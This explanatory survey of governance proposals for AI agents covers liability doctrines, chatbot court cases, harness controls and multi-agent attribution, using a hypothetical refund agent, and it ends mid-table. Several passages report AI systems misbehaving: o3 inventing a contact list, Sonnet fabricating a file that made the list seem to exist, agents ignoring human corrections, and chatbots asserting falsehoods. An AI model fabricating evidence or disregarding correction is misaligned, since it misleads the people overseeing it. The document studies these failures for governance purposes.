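# Academic governance frameworks for autonomous AI agents: accountability, oversight and lifecycle management

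## What AI agents are and what the frameworks try to govern

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools to reach a goal, with limited human involvement. A chatbot asked to help with a holiday produces an itinerary, while an agent can also book the flights. Since about 2023, legal scholars, computer scientists and policy researchers have proposed ways to govern these systems. Their proposals cover who is accountable for an agent's actions, how people supervise it, how outsiders can tell which agent they are dealing with, and how an organisation approves, changes and eventually switches off an agent. Many exist only as arguments or prototypes, and few have been tested in a working organisation.

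A hypothetical retailer that sells household goods online runs a refund agent in its customer-service department. The agent can read emails in the support inbox, look up orders (but not edit them), draft replies for an employee to check and send, and issue refunds to the customer's original payment method. It can refund up to $100 per order by itself, but needs an employee's approval for anything above that. The head of customer service is the agent's owner, meaning the person inside the company who answers for it.

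### How an agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. The rest of the agent is ordinary software, and *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes the core of that software as a loop. The software gives the model the current state of the task, checks the model's output for a request to use a tool, runs that tool, and returns the result to the model. It repeats these steps until the task looks complete.

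Suppose a customer writes that a $45 kettle arrived cracked. The software gives the model the email, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model first outputs a short plan and a request to look up the order. The software runs the search and adds the result, which shows one $45 kettle delivered on Tuesday. On the second pass, the model outputs a request for a $45 refund, which the software checks against the $100 limit and forwards to the payment system. On the third pass, the model produces an apology for an employee to send. Everything that reaches the outside world, including the refund request, goes through the software around the model, which is why so many proposals for controlling agents place their checks there.

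Engineers call this surrounding software a harness, or scaffolding. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) argues that it needs four parts by removing them one at a time. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, the model cannot perceive or change anything outside its text. Without context management, which selects what the model sees on each pass, old emails and search results pile up until the useful information gets lost. Without control mechanisms (limits, checks, and fixed code for sensitive steps), nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reported doing.

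De Macedo argues for a definition of a harness and tried it out on six coding products, but did not measure how well harnesses work. Under this definition, a control counts only if it does not depend on the model's obedience, a condition that matters a lot for governance. For example, writing "never refund more than $100" in the model's instructions would not meet the condition, but code in the refund tool that rejects any larger amount would.

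A company can approve a model and still know rather little about the agent. Developers now train leading models with particular harnesses in the loop, according to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, so the harness is part of how the agent behaves. A ready-made harness also does not include every control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews popular toolkits for building agents and lists the controls each one leaves out. OpenAI's Agents SDK, for instance, can check inputs and outputs and keep a trace of the run, but the deployer has to add checks on individual actions and narrow the permissions whenever one agent hands work to another.

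There is no agreed threshold at which a system becomes an agent. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for four properties: autonomy, the pursuit of high-level goals, the ability to change things in the world, and some generality across tasks. In practice, they wanted a system to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. They were choosing 30 widely used general-purpose products to document, so the refund agent, which does one job for one company, would not have qualified. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, which increases with the complexity of a system's goals and environment, its ability to adapt to surprises, and how long it runs without supervision. This approach seems better suited to governance, since the refund agent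 needs controls whether or not it is called an agent. But legislators and companies still have to decide where duties start.

### The people and organisations around an agent

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. A developer builds the model or the software around it, and a deployer puts the agent into use and runs it. The user gives the agent instructions in a particular session.

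For the refund agent, the AI company that trained the model and the software firm that built the harness are developers. The retailer is both deployer and principal, and its customer-service employees are the users. The customers have none of these roles. They may email the agent to ask for a refund, but it does not act for them. It should weigh their emails as information and is not bound to follow instructions in them.

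Papers define the roles differently. Shavit and colleagues call whoever builds the system on top of a model a "system deployer", while Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, count the same party among the developers. The difference matters when a rule places a duty on only developers or only deployers. Companies can also share a role. If an outside firm builds a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's model and servers, Shavit and colleagues count OpenAI as the model developer and both companies as deployers.

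The same white paper illustrates why this matters with an example. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, and the deployer could have required approval for purchases. The user could have chosen not to let the agent spend money, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Each can plausibly blame the others. Shavit and colleagues conclude that at least one person or legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, but they make no strong recommendation about which one.

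### Why agents strain existing governance

A chatbot's output usually causes harm only if a person acts on it, for example by running malicious code that the model wrote. An agent can break into a website itself, as Staufer and colleagues point out. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes this as a change from tools to actors. Reviewing outputs before anyone uses them is a reasonable safeguard for a text generator, but it comes too late if an agent has already made a payment.

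Speed makes this worse. Chan and colleagues worry that agents will take several consequential actions in quick succession before any human notices. Suppose the retailer changes its returns policy one evening and the refund agent misapplies the new text. By the time the head of customer service gets to work, the agent could have paid out hundreds of wrong refunds, each under the $100 limit per order, which does not cap the total.

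The number of steps also matters because, as Shavit and colleagues note, even rare errors compound over a long sequence of actions. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps fail independently, a 20-step task finishes without an error about 82% of the time (0.99^20), and a 100-step task about 37% of the time. These figures are only an illustration, since real steps are not independent and an agent can sometimes notice and repair a mistake. But they show why a deployer who has tested every step separately may still not know how reliably the agent completes the whole task.

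Some harms take a long time to show. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them, makes the hiring decision and then analyses how the new employees perform. A bias in such a system could persist for years and might be visible only to someone comparing many companies.

An agent can also call copies of itself or start new agents for parts of a task, so stopping it may mean finding and stopping all of them. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no method for determining when one agent had created another. Agents that share a model may also share its flaws, and nearly all of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families.

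When Chan and colleagues set out these worries, agents still struggled with simple tasks, so many of the worries were predictions. The case rests mostly on how agents work and much less on recorded incidents.

Organisations can start from general standards. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), from the US standards agency, divides AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. Researchers think agents need more. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) says such frameworks cover what to govern but leave open how to build it. UC Berkeley researchers who produced a 2026 risk profile for agents think approaches centred on the model cannot deal adequately with systems that make their own decisions, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*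 (2026). In February 2026, NIST opened separate work on agents, including research on their security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

### From electronic contracts to agent governance

Legal scholars took up this subject about thirty years before the current frameworks. In 1992 Lawrence Solum discussed whether an artificial intelligence could serve as a trustee, and Leon Wein argued that unattended machines should bear liability separately from their human masters. *Can Computers Make Contracts?* (Allen and Widdison, 1996) describes a sale in which a buyer asks a merchant's computer for the price of some widgets. The computer checks the stock, calculates a price with a formula it has evolved for itself, accepts the order, has the goods dispatched and debits the buyer's account, all without the merchant ever knowing.

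On the classical account, a contract requires agreement between the parties, and Allen and Widdison could not easily find the seller's agreement when a computer made the sale autonomously. The computer was not a legal person, so its intention did not count. The merchant had never heard of the sale, so had no intention about it. It was also hard to believe that the program embodied the merchant's intention when it made the decision autonomously. They considered treating the computer as a legal person and treating it as a mere machine. Likewise, no one at the retailer individually decides on the refunds under $100 that its agent issues.

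Computer scientists were building theories of agents in the same decade. In one influential model, an agent has beliefs about the world, desires about outcomes and intentions that it commits to. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, today's agents differ from those earlier designs because they use a language model to reason in ordinary words and act by calling software tools. People could instruct AutoGPT, an early example from 2023, to do market research or order food, though Kolt concedes that it was not especially reliable.

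In the OpenAI white paper, published the same year, Shavit and colleagues proposed seven practices: test whether the agent suits the task, restrict its actions and require approval for the serious ones, give it cautious defaults, make its activity legible, monitor it automatically, make its actions attributable, and keep the ability to interrupt it. They listed open questions about the practices and presented them as a starting point for debate. They ran no experiments. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in how agents are governed, and released its own agent, Operator, in January 2025.

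After that the literature grew quickly. Staufer and colleagues found more than twice as many papers on Google Scholar mentioning "AI agent" or "agentic AI" from 2025 as from 2020 to 2024 combined. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of research on validating agents, included 262 papers, of which 209 date from 2025 or the first three months of 2026. Only 35 of the 262 dealt mainly with regulation, standards or governance, though a review of validation was likely to include more engineering papers than legal ones.

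### Four kinds of proposal

Most of the governance writing develops legal theory, proposes shared infrastructure, sets out an organisational framework, or describes working software. Each type applies to the refund agent.

Legal theory addresses who should bear the loss if an AI agent refunds a fraudster. Kolt, for example, analyzes AI agents using the law and economics of people who act for others. Such work relies on reasoning from doctrine and precedent, which a court or legislature may not follow.

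The retailer's bank might want to know that a refund request came from an agent, and whose agent it was. No retailer can arrange that alone, so it requires shared infrastructure. Chan and colleagues assess three measures: identifiers that show which agent is acting, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. They do not advocate immediate adoption, because the measures could damage privacy and concentrate power.

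Organisational frameworks cover matters inside the company, such as who may raise the $100 limit and after what checks. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) is built on transparency, accountability and trustworthiness, and an agent gains autonomy in stages as it passes successive validation. This seems sensible, but a company would have to try it and count the bad refunds to find out whether it prevents them.

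*Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes a design in which an agent reasons through four layers of rules before it acts: rules for the whole organisation, the workflow, the particular agent and the situation. Its case studies evaluate, among other things, how accurately agents complied and whether they escalated the right cases to people, which is more evaluation than most proposals offer. But the checking takes place within the agent's own reasoning, so it arguably would not count as a control under de Macedo's definition.

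A paper's subject does not reliably indicate what evidence it contains. For example, *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) is about enforcing policies while an agent runs. It includes formal definitions and worked examples of policies, but no implementation or experimental results.

### What a systematic review found

Raji and Bashir (2026) tried to survey the field systematically in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*. They searched Google Scholar, the ACM Digital Library and three other collections for work from 2020 to 2025, and got more than 3,000 results. Restricting these to AI governance left about 995. They then dropped 552 papers on physical machines such as drones and self-driving cars, and 389 on other kinds of AI, including chatbots. Of the remaining 54, they excluded 33 that lacked formal peer review, which left 21.

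Almost all of the 21 are conceptual papers, technical proposals or legal analyses. Only one is labelled "empirical" in Raji and Bashir's table, a study by Vu and colleagues of what practitioners think about governing agents in business processes. Raji and Bashir also found no generally accepted definition of an agent. When scholars discuss responsibility in terms of principal and agent, they rely on common law, the tradition of England and the United States, and leave out civil, religious and customary law, so their discussions would be of little use to a French or Brazilian retailer. Raji and Bashir suggest future empirical studies of what developers actually do and of how agents' privacy policies treat personal data.

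The review's peer-review filter removed more papers than it kept, in a field where much of the work first appears in preprints and company reports. The OpenAI white paper is not among the 21 papers included. The search also ended before the rush of publications in 2026. The review is therefore better evidence about the peer-reviewed core than about the whole field, and engineers may well have tested more than it suggests.

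*When Agent Governance Helps* (2026), a later synthesis that included such informal literature, still reached a similar view. It found plenty of writing on what a management system should require, but little on an operating model that a software team could run. It describes a consensus that governance matters and an unresolved debate about how much an organisation needs, of what kind, and when it is worthwhile.

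## Who answers for what an agent does

Suppose a customer emails the refund agent to say that a $90 blender never arrived. The delivery record shows a signature, but the agent misreads the record and pays. Over one weekend it makes the same mistake for 300 customers, which costs the retailer $27,000. Somebody should have to explain how this happened, but someone else may bear the loss, perhaps after a lawsuit. The head of customer service might answer to the board for the refunds while the retailer, or its software supplier, pays for them.

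Most academic writing on the subject is legal scholarship, and much of it starts from rules that courts developed for people who delegate work to others.

### Kolt's analysis

Kolt draws on economics and the common law of agency. Economists study principal-agent problems, which arise because the person doing a job has different goals from the person who wants it done, and usually knows more about the job. Common-law courts have worked out what agents owe their principals and when principals answer for their agents. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises these rules for US lawyers. Kolt identifies four problems from this literature that recur with AI agents.

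One problem is information asymmetry. A principal often cannot judge an agent's competence beforehand or the quality of its work afterwards. The retailer, for example, may not discover the blender refunds until someone checks the accounts. Under the Restatement, a human agent must make reasonable efforts to pass on facts the principal would want. Kolt wants AI agents to do the same, but researchers cannot yet reliably establish what a model "knows" or whether it reports this accurately.

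An agent's authority is hard to determine because instructions are always incomplete. Kolt takes an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The user does not specify which platform to use, what to sell or which sales tactics are acceptable. Human agents face the same gaps, and under the common law they should reasonably infer what the principal wants and sometimes ask.

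A human agent also owes the principal loyalty and may not, for example, exploit the principal's confidential information. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But for-profit companies build them, and an agent might use a customer's data to train new models that the customer never asked for. Kolt suggests regulators could presume an agent disloyal until it explains how its actions serve the user.

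The last problem is delegation. A human agent may normally appoint a subagent only if the principal seems to consent, or in an emergency when the principal cannot be reached. Some AI agents routinely create subagents. If a subagent discovers a problem, should it tell only the agent that created it, or also the human principal? The common law offers some guidance, but Kolt doubts that it can settle such questions.

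People usually manage these problems with incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and Kolt thinks all of them may fail with AI agents. Bonuses and fines work on people who want money, but "robots don't necessarily care about money", as the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey put it. A developer could build an agent that does care about its own resources, but this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. It would also miss the usual cause of failure. The refund agent makes mistakes because it is bad at reading delivery records, not because it wants to cheat the retailer.

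The speed and scale at which agents work make them hard to monitor. If employees had to check every refund, the agent would save the retailer little work. Other AI agents could do the checking, which Kolt considers promising but risky because they can fail in the same ways. Enforcement is also difficult, because dismissal, prison and disgrace deter only those who care about them. The retailer can switch its agent off, but this may be expensive if the business depends on it.

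Kolt therefore proposes three principles. Inclusivity means that agents should serve interests beyond those of their users, since an agent perfectly loyal to a shopkeeper might discriminate unfairly on price. Visibility means giving agents identifiers, logging their activity and giving outside auditors better access. Liability means dividing legal responsibility among those who design, operate and use agents. The article leaves many questions open, including whose interests an agent should serve when they conflict, and it does not test whether these measures would reduce harm.

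### Where the analogy with human agents breaks

Kolt uses agency law to think about AI agents without claiming that it applies to them. Under the Restatement, a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, at least "at present". Some scholars dispute this. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, for instance, argue that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as systems become more autonomous. Simon Chesterman thinks the doctrine stops being useful where autonomy causes the most trouble, because a principal is not liable for acts outside the agent's actual or apparent authority. For example, the retailer authorised its agent to give refunds for missing goods. If the retailer could disown refunds for goods that arrived, there would be nobody else to pursue, since the agent has no money and no court can summon it.

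Comparing an AI agent to a new employee works well at the start of the relationship. Both raise the problems of vague instructions and unknown competence, and the remedies (narrow tasks at first, clear limits and a habit of asking questions) carry over fairly easily. The comparison works much worse once something has gone wrong, because much of the law assumes an agent who can pay, suffer or feel ashamed.

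Software is easier to govern than a clerk in some respects. The retailer can have its agent record every step automatically, and engineers can run the agent through thousands of test cases, far more than they could ask of a clerk. But the agent makes 300 mistakes in a weekend, while a clerk who misreads delivery records will probably make only a handful before a colleague notices.

### Responsibility gaps and crumple zones

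In 2004, well before language models could use tools, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it to some degree. Neither the makers nor the operators of a machine that learns from experience can fully do so. When such a machine causes harm, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed. Matthias called this the responsibility gap, and thought society would have to either give up such machines or find a way to live with the gap.

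The argument is stronger for individual actions than for the decisions behind them. Nobody at the retailer could have predicted that the agent would misread one particular signature. But somebody decided to let a system with a known error rate pay out money over a weekend without a cap on the total, and it is fair to ask that person why. The law can also make people pay without blaming them, as it does with keepers of wild animals, so the gap in liability is smaller than the gap in moral responsibility.

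Madeleine Clare Elish described almost the opposite danger, in which a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots misunderstood the situation. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors and gave less attention to how automation had shaped their skills and their task.

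At the retailer, the obvious person to hold responsible is the employee who approves refunds above $100. If this employee handles 200 requests an hour, the approvals will be close to automatic, yet each will be logged under the employee's name. A company can have no senior person answering for the agent while a junior one answers for far too much.

### Four rules for deciding who pays

An employer generally pays for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Anat Lior argued for applying this rule to AI by analogy in 2020, in one of the 21 papers that Raji and Bashir reviewed. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) points out that a company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their inaccuracies. It should not escape that liability by having software write them. The rule also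 gives the injured person an obvious party to sue, and it puts the cost on the business that profits from the agent and decides what it may do.

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) objects that an AI is not a legal person and so cannot be an employee. Employers' liability also depends on control over how the work is done, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, and a deployer may have little control over an unpredictable agent. *Operational Agency* (2026) warns of a "systemic enterprise responsibility gap", in which the agent's autonomy shields the company that benefits from it. Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, saw a perverse incentive here because operators could avoid liability by failing to control their programs.

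These are good reasons for a judge to hesitate before extending the existing doctrine, but weaker reasons to reject the rule itself, since a legislature could make deployers liable without treating software as an employee. US anti-discrimination law already comes close to such a rule. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* notes that employers are liable when hiring software has discriminatory effects, even if a vendor built it.

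Alternatively, the developer could be liable for a defective product, as a carmaker is for faulty brakes. The developer can fix a flaw for every customer at once, whereas the retailer cannot see inside the model. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites legal scholars who expect this kind of liability to push developers towards safer designs. Some would also use the law of unjust enrichment to take away developers' profits made unjustly at other people's expense.

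It is unclear whether US law treats an agent as a product. *Operational Agency* cites a 1991 ruling that an informational book is not a product for strict liability, which is liability without proof of carelessness. Companion chatbots may be treated differently after *Garcia*, a recent case involving a companion chatbot, but *Operational Agency* doubts that this helps with purely functional agents that lack human-like design. Defects are also hard to identify when the deployer has supplied the instructions, data and permissions. If the 300 refunds happened because the retailer gave the agent an ambiguous returns policy, it is difficult to see what the model's developer did wrong.

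*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) would instead hold people liable for their decisions that shaped the agent's behaviour. It compares them to parents, who can be negligent in how they bring up a child, in handing over the car keys, or in ignoring what the child does afterwards. A developer can similarly be negligent in training a model, a deployer in giving an agent a job it cannot do, and a supervisor in failing to step in. Anyone who chooses to use an especially dangerous agent would be strictly liable, like the keeper of a wild animal.

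This probably matches most people's sense of fairness better than making one party pay for everything. But to prove a claim, an injured customer would have to reconstruct decisions made inside several companies, each with an interest in blaming the others. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum discussed this difficulty in 1996 as the problem of "many hands". Courts could ease it by letting the customer collect the full amount from any one of the companies and leaving them to divide the cost.

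If liability follows the control that a company actually exercised, Oliver's perverse incentive returns. Kolt avoids this by asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. A retailer that never looks at its agent's refunds has exercised hardly any control over them, but it could easily have set a daily cap, so it would still be liable. Kolt also borrows the Restatement's idea that a principal answers for negligence in selecting, training and supervising an agent.

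Kolt is less sure about two other parts of agency law. The Restatement limits liability for negligence to foreseeable harm, which may allow too many people to escape liability if AI agents are highly unpredictable. It also holds agents with special skills to a higher standard. Applying that standard to AI agents could discourage the richest developers from building specialised ones and leave the work to smaller companies that do it less safely.

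The most radical option is to give agents some limited legal status, with insurance or funds of their own to pay for harm. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for agents that trade through a blockchain, sets out three ways to pay: a human sponsor could bear full liability, every agent could carry insurance, or agents could post cryptocurrency as collateral. The proposal starts with sponsors and moves gradually towards insurance and collateral. ETHOS, a proposed registry of agents, also combines limited legal status with compulsory insurance. This option is attractive because an injured person could be paid quickly, without first proving who was at fault.

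Critics fear that giving agents legal status would let the people involved escape blame. Nissenbaum called this using the computer as a scapegoat, and an agent with a small deposit could take the blame for a wealthy owner. *The Agent Economy* warns that liable sponsors would keep tight control of their agents and so limit their potential, but for governance such control looks more like an advantage. Insurance seems to be the useful part of the idea, and it does not depend on legal status, since cars must be insured even though they are not legal persons.

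### What courts have decided

There is little case law on any of these rules. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36. The airline then refused the reduction because a page the chatbot had linked to ruled out requests made after travel.

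Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also held that customers had no reason to check one page against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

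The decision is a minor one from a small-claims tribunal. An employee represented Air Canada, and the airline never explained what kind of chatbot it was using. The tribunal also did not address the debate about employers. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, observes that Air Canada, not the tribunal, borrowed ideas from agency and employment law. The tribunal treated the chatbot's answer as the airline's own statement and asked whether the airline had been careless.

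The Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany went into more detail in May 2026. Aesthetify, a company offering cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website that answered questions and booked appointments. When asked whether the company's two managing directors, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot said yes and offered an appointment. Neither had completed specialist training. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued and has published the judgment.

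Aesthetify's defence closely resembled the arguments that scholars had predicted. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that nobody could trace how it had produced its answers, that an outside firm had built it from accurate website text, and that customers know AI makes mistakes. The judges rejected all of these arguments. They regarded the chatbot as a technical means that Aesthetify used to communicate, and found that the company had sufficient control over it, citing how easily it had fixed the problem after the complaint with a new instruction and a filter for the word "Facharzt" (specialist). Even if a duty of care had been the right test, they thought the company should have expected customers to ask about qualifications.

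The court ordered the company to stop making the claims and to pay €260 in warning costs, with fines of up to €250,000 for repetition. The order is against the company, although DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the doctors as liable. The court awarded no damages to customers and left open what happens when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final as of June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

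Another German court, in Munich, ruled against Google after its AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, falsely linked two publishers to scams. According to RIMPA's *German Court Rules Google Can Be Held Liable for AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026), the claims did not appear in the underlying search results, so Google's own system had created them. The court granted a temporary injunction, and Security Management reported that Google would appeal.

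A Chinese court reached the opposite result. In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. Sixth Tone reported that it kept insisting the campus existed and, when Liang produced proof that it didn't, suggested suing for compensation at the Hangzhou Internet Court. It had also promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan and lost in January 2026. According to City News Service, the court held that an AI has no legal capacity to make a binding promise. CADE Project's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors* explains that the court also treated the chatbot's output as a service, not a product, so Liang had to show fault and actual damage. Neither side appealed, and the law firm Gowling WLG describes the judgment as final.

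The cases differ in their facts as well as their legal systems. Air Canada and Aesthetify put chatbots on their own websites to tell customers about their services. Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university that the chatbot's provider did not run. A business therefore seems more likely to answer for what an AI system says on its behalf about its own prices, policies or staff. The refund agent's emails to customers are clearly statements of this kind.

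All four disputes were about false statements, though. None involved an agent that had paid the wrong person or deleted a file, so they are only indirect evidence of how a court would treat such a case. DLA Piper wrote in June 2026 that no US court appeared to have decided even a chatbot case like these four.

Since the start of 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". The statute, published by Public.Law as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A deployer can therefore still blame the developer or argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem, and the statute does not settle whether the deployer or the developer should pay.

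### EU liability law

The European Union has chosen a form of developer liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, counts software and AI systems as products and AI providers as manufacturers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that producers are strictly liable for defects, including those that arise from what a system learns after deployment. If a claimant shows damage and the producer withholds court-ordered technical evidence, the court presumes a defect. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

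The directive would not help with the blender refunds because it does not cover purely financial losses. It entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, and damage to property or data outside professional use. The retailer could not use it to recover $27,000 from a developer, nor could a customer use it to recover money lost because the agent wrongly refused a refund. Someone might well have a claim if an agent destroyed their personal photographs. Much of what office agents do is move money and information for businesses, so the directive will probably matter less for them than its broad definition of a product suggests.

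A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have dealt with claims based on fault. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have let courts presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's fault had caused a system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and later withdrew the proposal. The EU AI Act imposes duties that apply before any harm occurs, but it has no civil liability rules. People who want to sue a careless deployer must therefore rely mainly on national law, with its ordinary rules of proof.

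### Who answers inside the company

A court may order the retailer to pay without establishing which employee made the mistake, but the retailer has to find out, or the refunds will happen again. Shavit and colleagues' principle is that every uncompensated direct harm should have an accountable person or legal entity. It is useful here mainly as a test before launch of whether the company can say who would answer for each way the agent could cause harm. The principle is only a minimum, and the word "direct" excludes harms with no single cause. An organisation can also satisfy it on paper by naming itself, without making clear to employees who must act.

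*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a more demanding standard. It is mainly about the laboratories that build the most advanced AI, but its questions are intended for any company that uses AI. Each consequential decision should have a named owner, "not a committee, function, or title". Someone whose pay does not depend on the decision should have the chance to challenge it beforehand, and the record should show what happened to the challenge. Somebody must also have the power to stop the system, and must have used or tested that power. The paper supports these requirements with precedents from other fields, such as the cord that lets any worker halt a Toyota production line, not with a trial on AI agents.

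At the retailer, the head of customer service is the refund agent's owner and answers for whether it should be doing this job. An approver, perhaps the finance director, signs off on the launch and any increase in the $100 limit. Each safeguard also needs a control owner, who makes sure it works. An engineer on the payments team might own the check that rejects refunds above the limit.

Who should answer for the 300 refunds depends on what went wrong. If nobody tested the agent on disputed deliveries, the head of customer service should explain why it went live, and the finance director should explain why the launch got approval. If the retailer had a daily cap but a software update disabled it, the engineer should explain why no alarm went off. If a supplier changed the model without warning, the retailer may have a claim under its contract, but the owner still has to explain why nobody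 checked the agent after the change. The employees who approve larger refunds don't have to answer for these, because each was under $100.

A named owner can easily become a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for failures they had no means to prevent. This would happen if the head of customer service were named as an agent's owner but could not change its instructions, see the refunds it issues or switch it off at the weekend. Rosenbacke and colleagues want whoever has the power to intervene to have the information, authority, independence and time to do so.

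They also distinguish answerability from accountability. A record of who decided what makes people answerable, but they are accountable only if their explanation can lead to a consequence such as a correction, compensation or a sanction. A review should judge the decision on what the owner knew at the time, not on how it turned out. Otherwise owners learn to avoid difficult cases, like a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. The refund agent's owner could do the same by sending every claim to an employee, which would prevent another weekend like the one with the blenders but leave the retailer with little need for the agent.

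## Tracing responsibility when many agents and people act

Naming an owner settles who has to explain a failure but does not show what caused it. The cause is harder to find when agents pass work to one another, because the agent that makes a bad payment may be acting on a mistake made several steps earlier.

Suppose the retailer adds a second agent, owned by the finance department, that checks refund claims for fraud. The refund agent sends it an account number and gets back a rating of "low" or "high". The fraud agent follows a file of instructions to rate customers "high" if they have made more than ten claims in 90 days. The finance department cut that number to three in the spring, but nobody updated the file.

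A customer who has made six claims in the past two months asks for an $80 refund on a pair of headphones. The fraud agent follows its file and rates the risk "low". An employee had written in the order record that someone should check this customer before paying, but the refund agent relies on the rating and pays. The harness allows the payment because it is under $100.

The refund agent's log shows a claim, a clean fraud check and a payment within its limit, while the fraud agent's log shows that it applied its instructions correctly. Someone has to combine the logs and compare the file with the current policy to find the outdated number. Even then, the cause is debatable, because either an updated file or a refund agent that acted on the note would have prevented the refund. The head of customer service owns the agent that paid and the finance department owns the agent that gave the rating,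 but perhaps nobody owns the connection between them.

Researchers have planted very similar faults in test systems. In one example from *TRACE* (2026), an instruction file routes invoices under $50,000 to ordinary accounts payable, although the current policy sets the threshold at $25,000. The system therefore misroutes a $45,000 invoice, and later steps ignore two fields showing that the procurement department still has to review it.

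### The Gradient Institute's framework

The most detailed official treatment of such failures is *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote for the Australian government in August 2026. The report draws on published research and conversations with companies, and lists possible controls without measuring how well each one works.

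Four practices come under strain when agents interact. Attribution means establishing which agents and principals caused an outcome. Authorisation means ensuring each agent acts within a mandate from its principal. Oversight means that people can see and understand what agents are doing and step in. Evaluation means checking that the whole system is fit for its purpose.

Attribution can fail because the records are incomplete, or because nobody can tell from complete records which step was decisive. Reid and colleagues also describe "diffuse causation", where many individually reasonable actions combine to cause harm and no single step is decisive. Better logs help with the first two problems. With diffuse causation, investigators can only attribute the harm to the whole group of agents. Even if they identify a responsible agent, they may not be able to trace it to a person, for example if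 several departments' agents share one login.

Reid and colleagues give a real example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, while four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Agents that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. The four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The fabrication clearly came from o3, but it would probably have done much less damage without Sonnet's file.

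The other practices also have problems. An agent that is not allowed to issue refunds could ask the refund agent to issue one, and the refund agent might treat the request as authorised. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy", and the remedy is to check authority again before every sensitive action. Human reviewers can struggle to follow reasoning that is spread over several agents' logs. Testing agents separately also misses failures that arise between them, even if the fraud agent passes every test of whether it follows its file and the refund agent passes every test of whether it respects fraud ratings.

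How much a deployer can do about these problems depends on who governs the other agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings, which they call singular governance, federated governance and open environments.

| Practice | One organisation governs every agent | Several organisations share rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The deployer can join all the logs and link every agent to an owner | It holds only its own logs and needs partners to supply theirs | It may never learn who runs the other agent |
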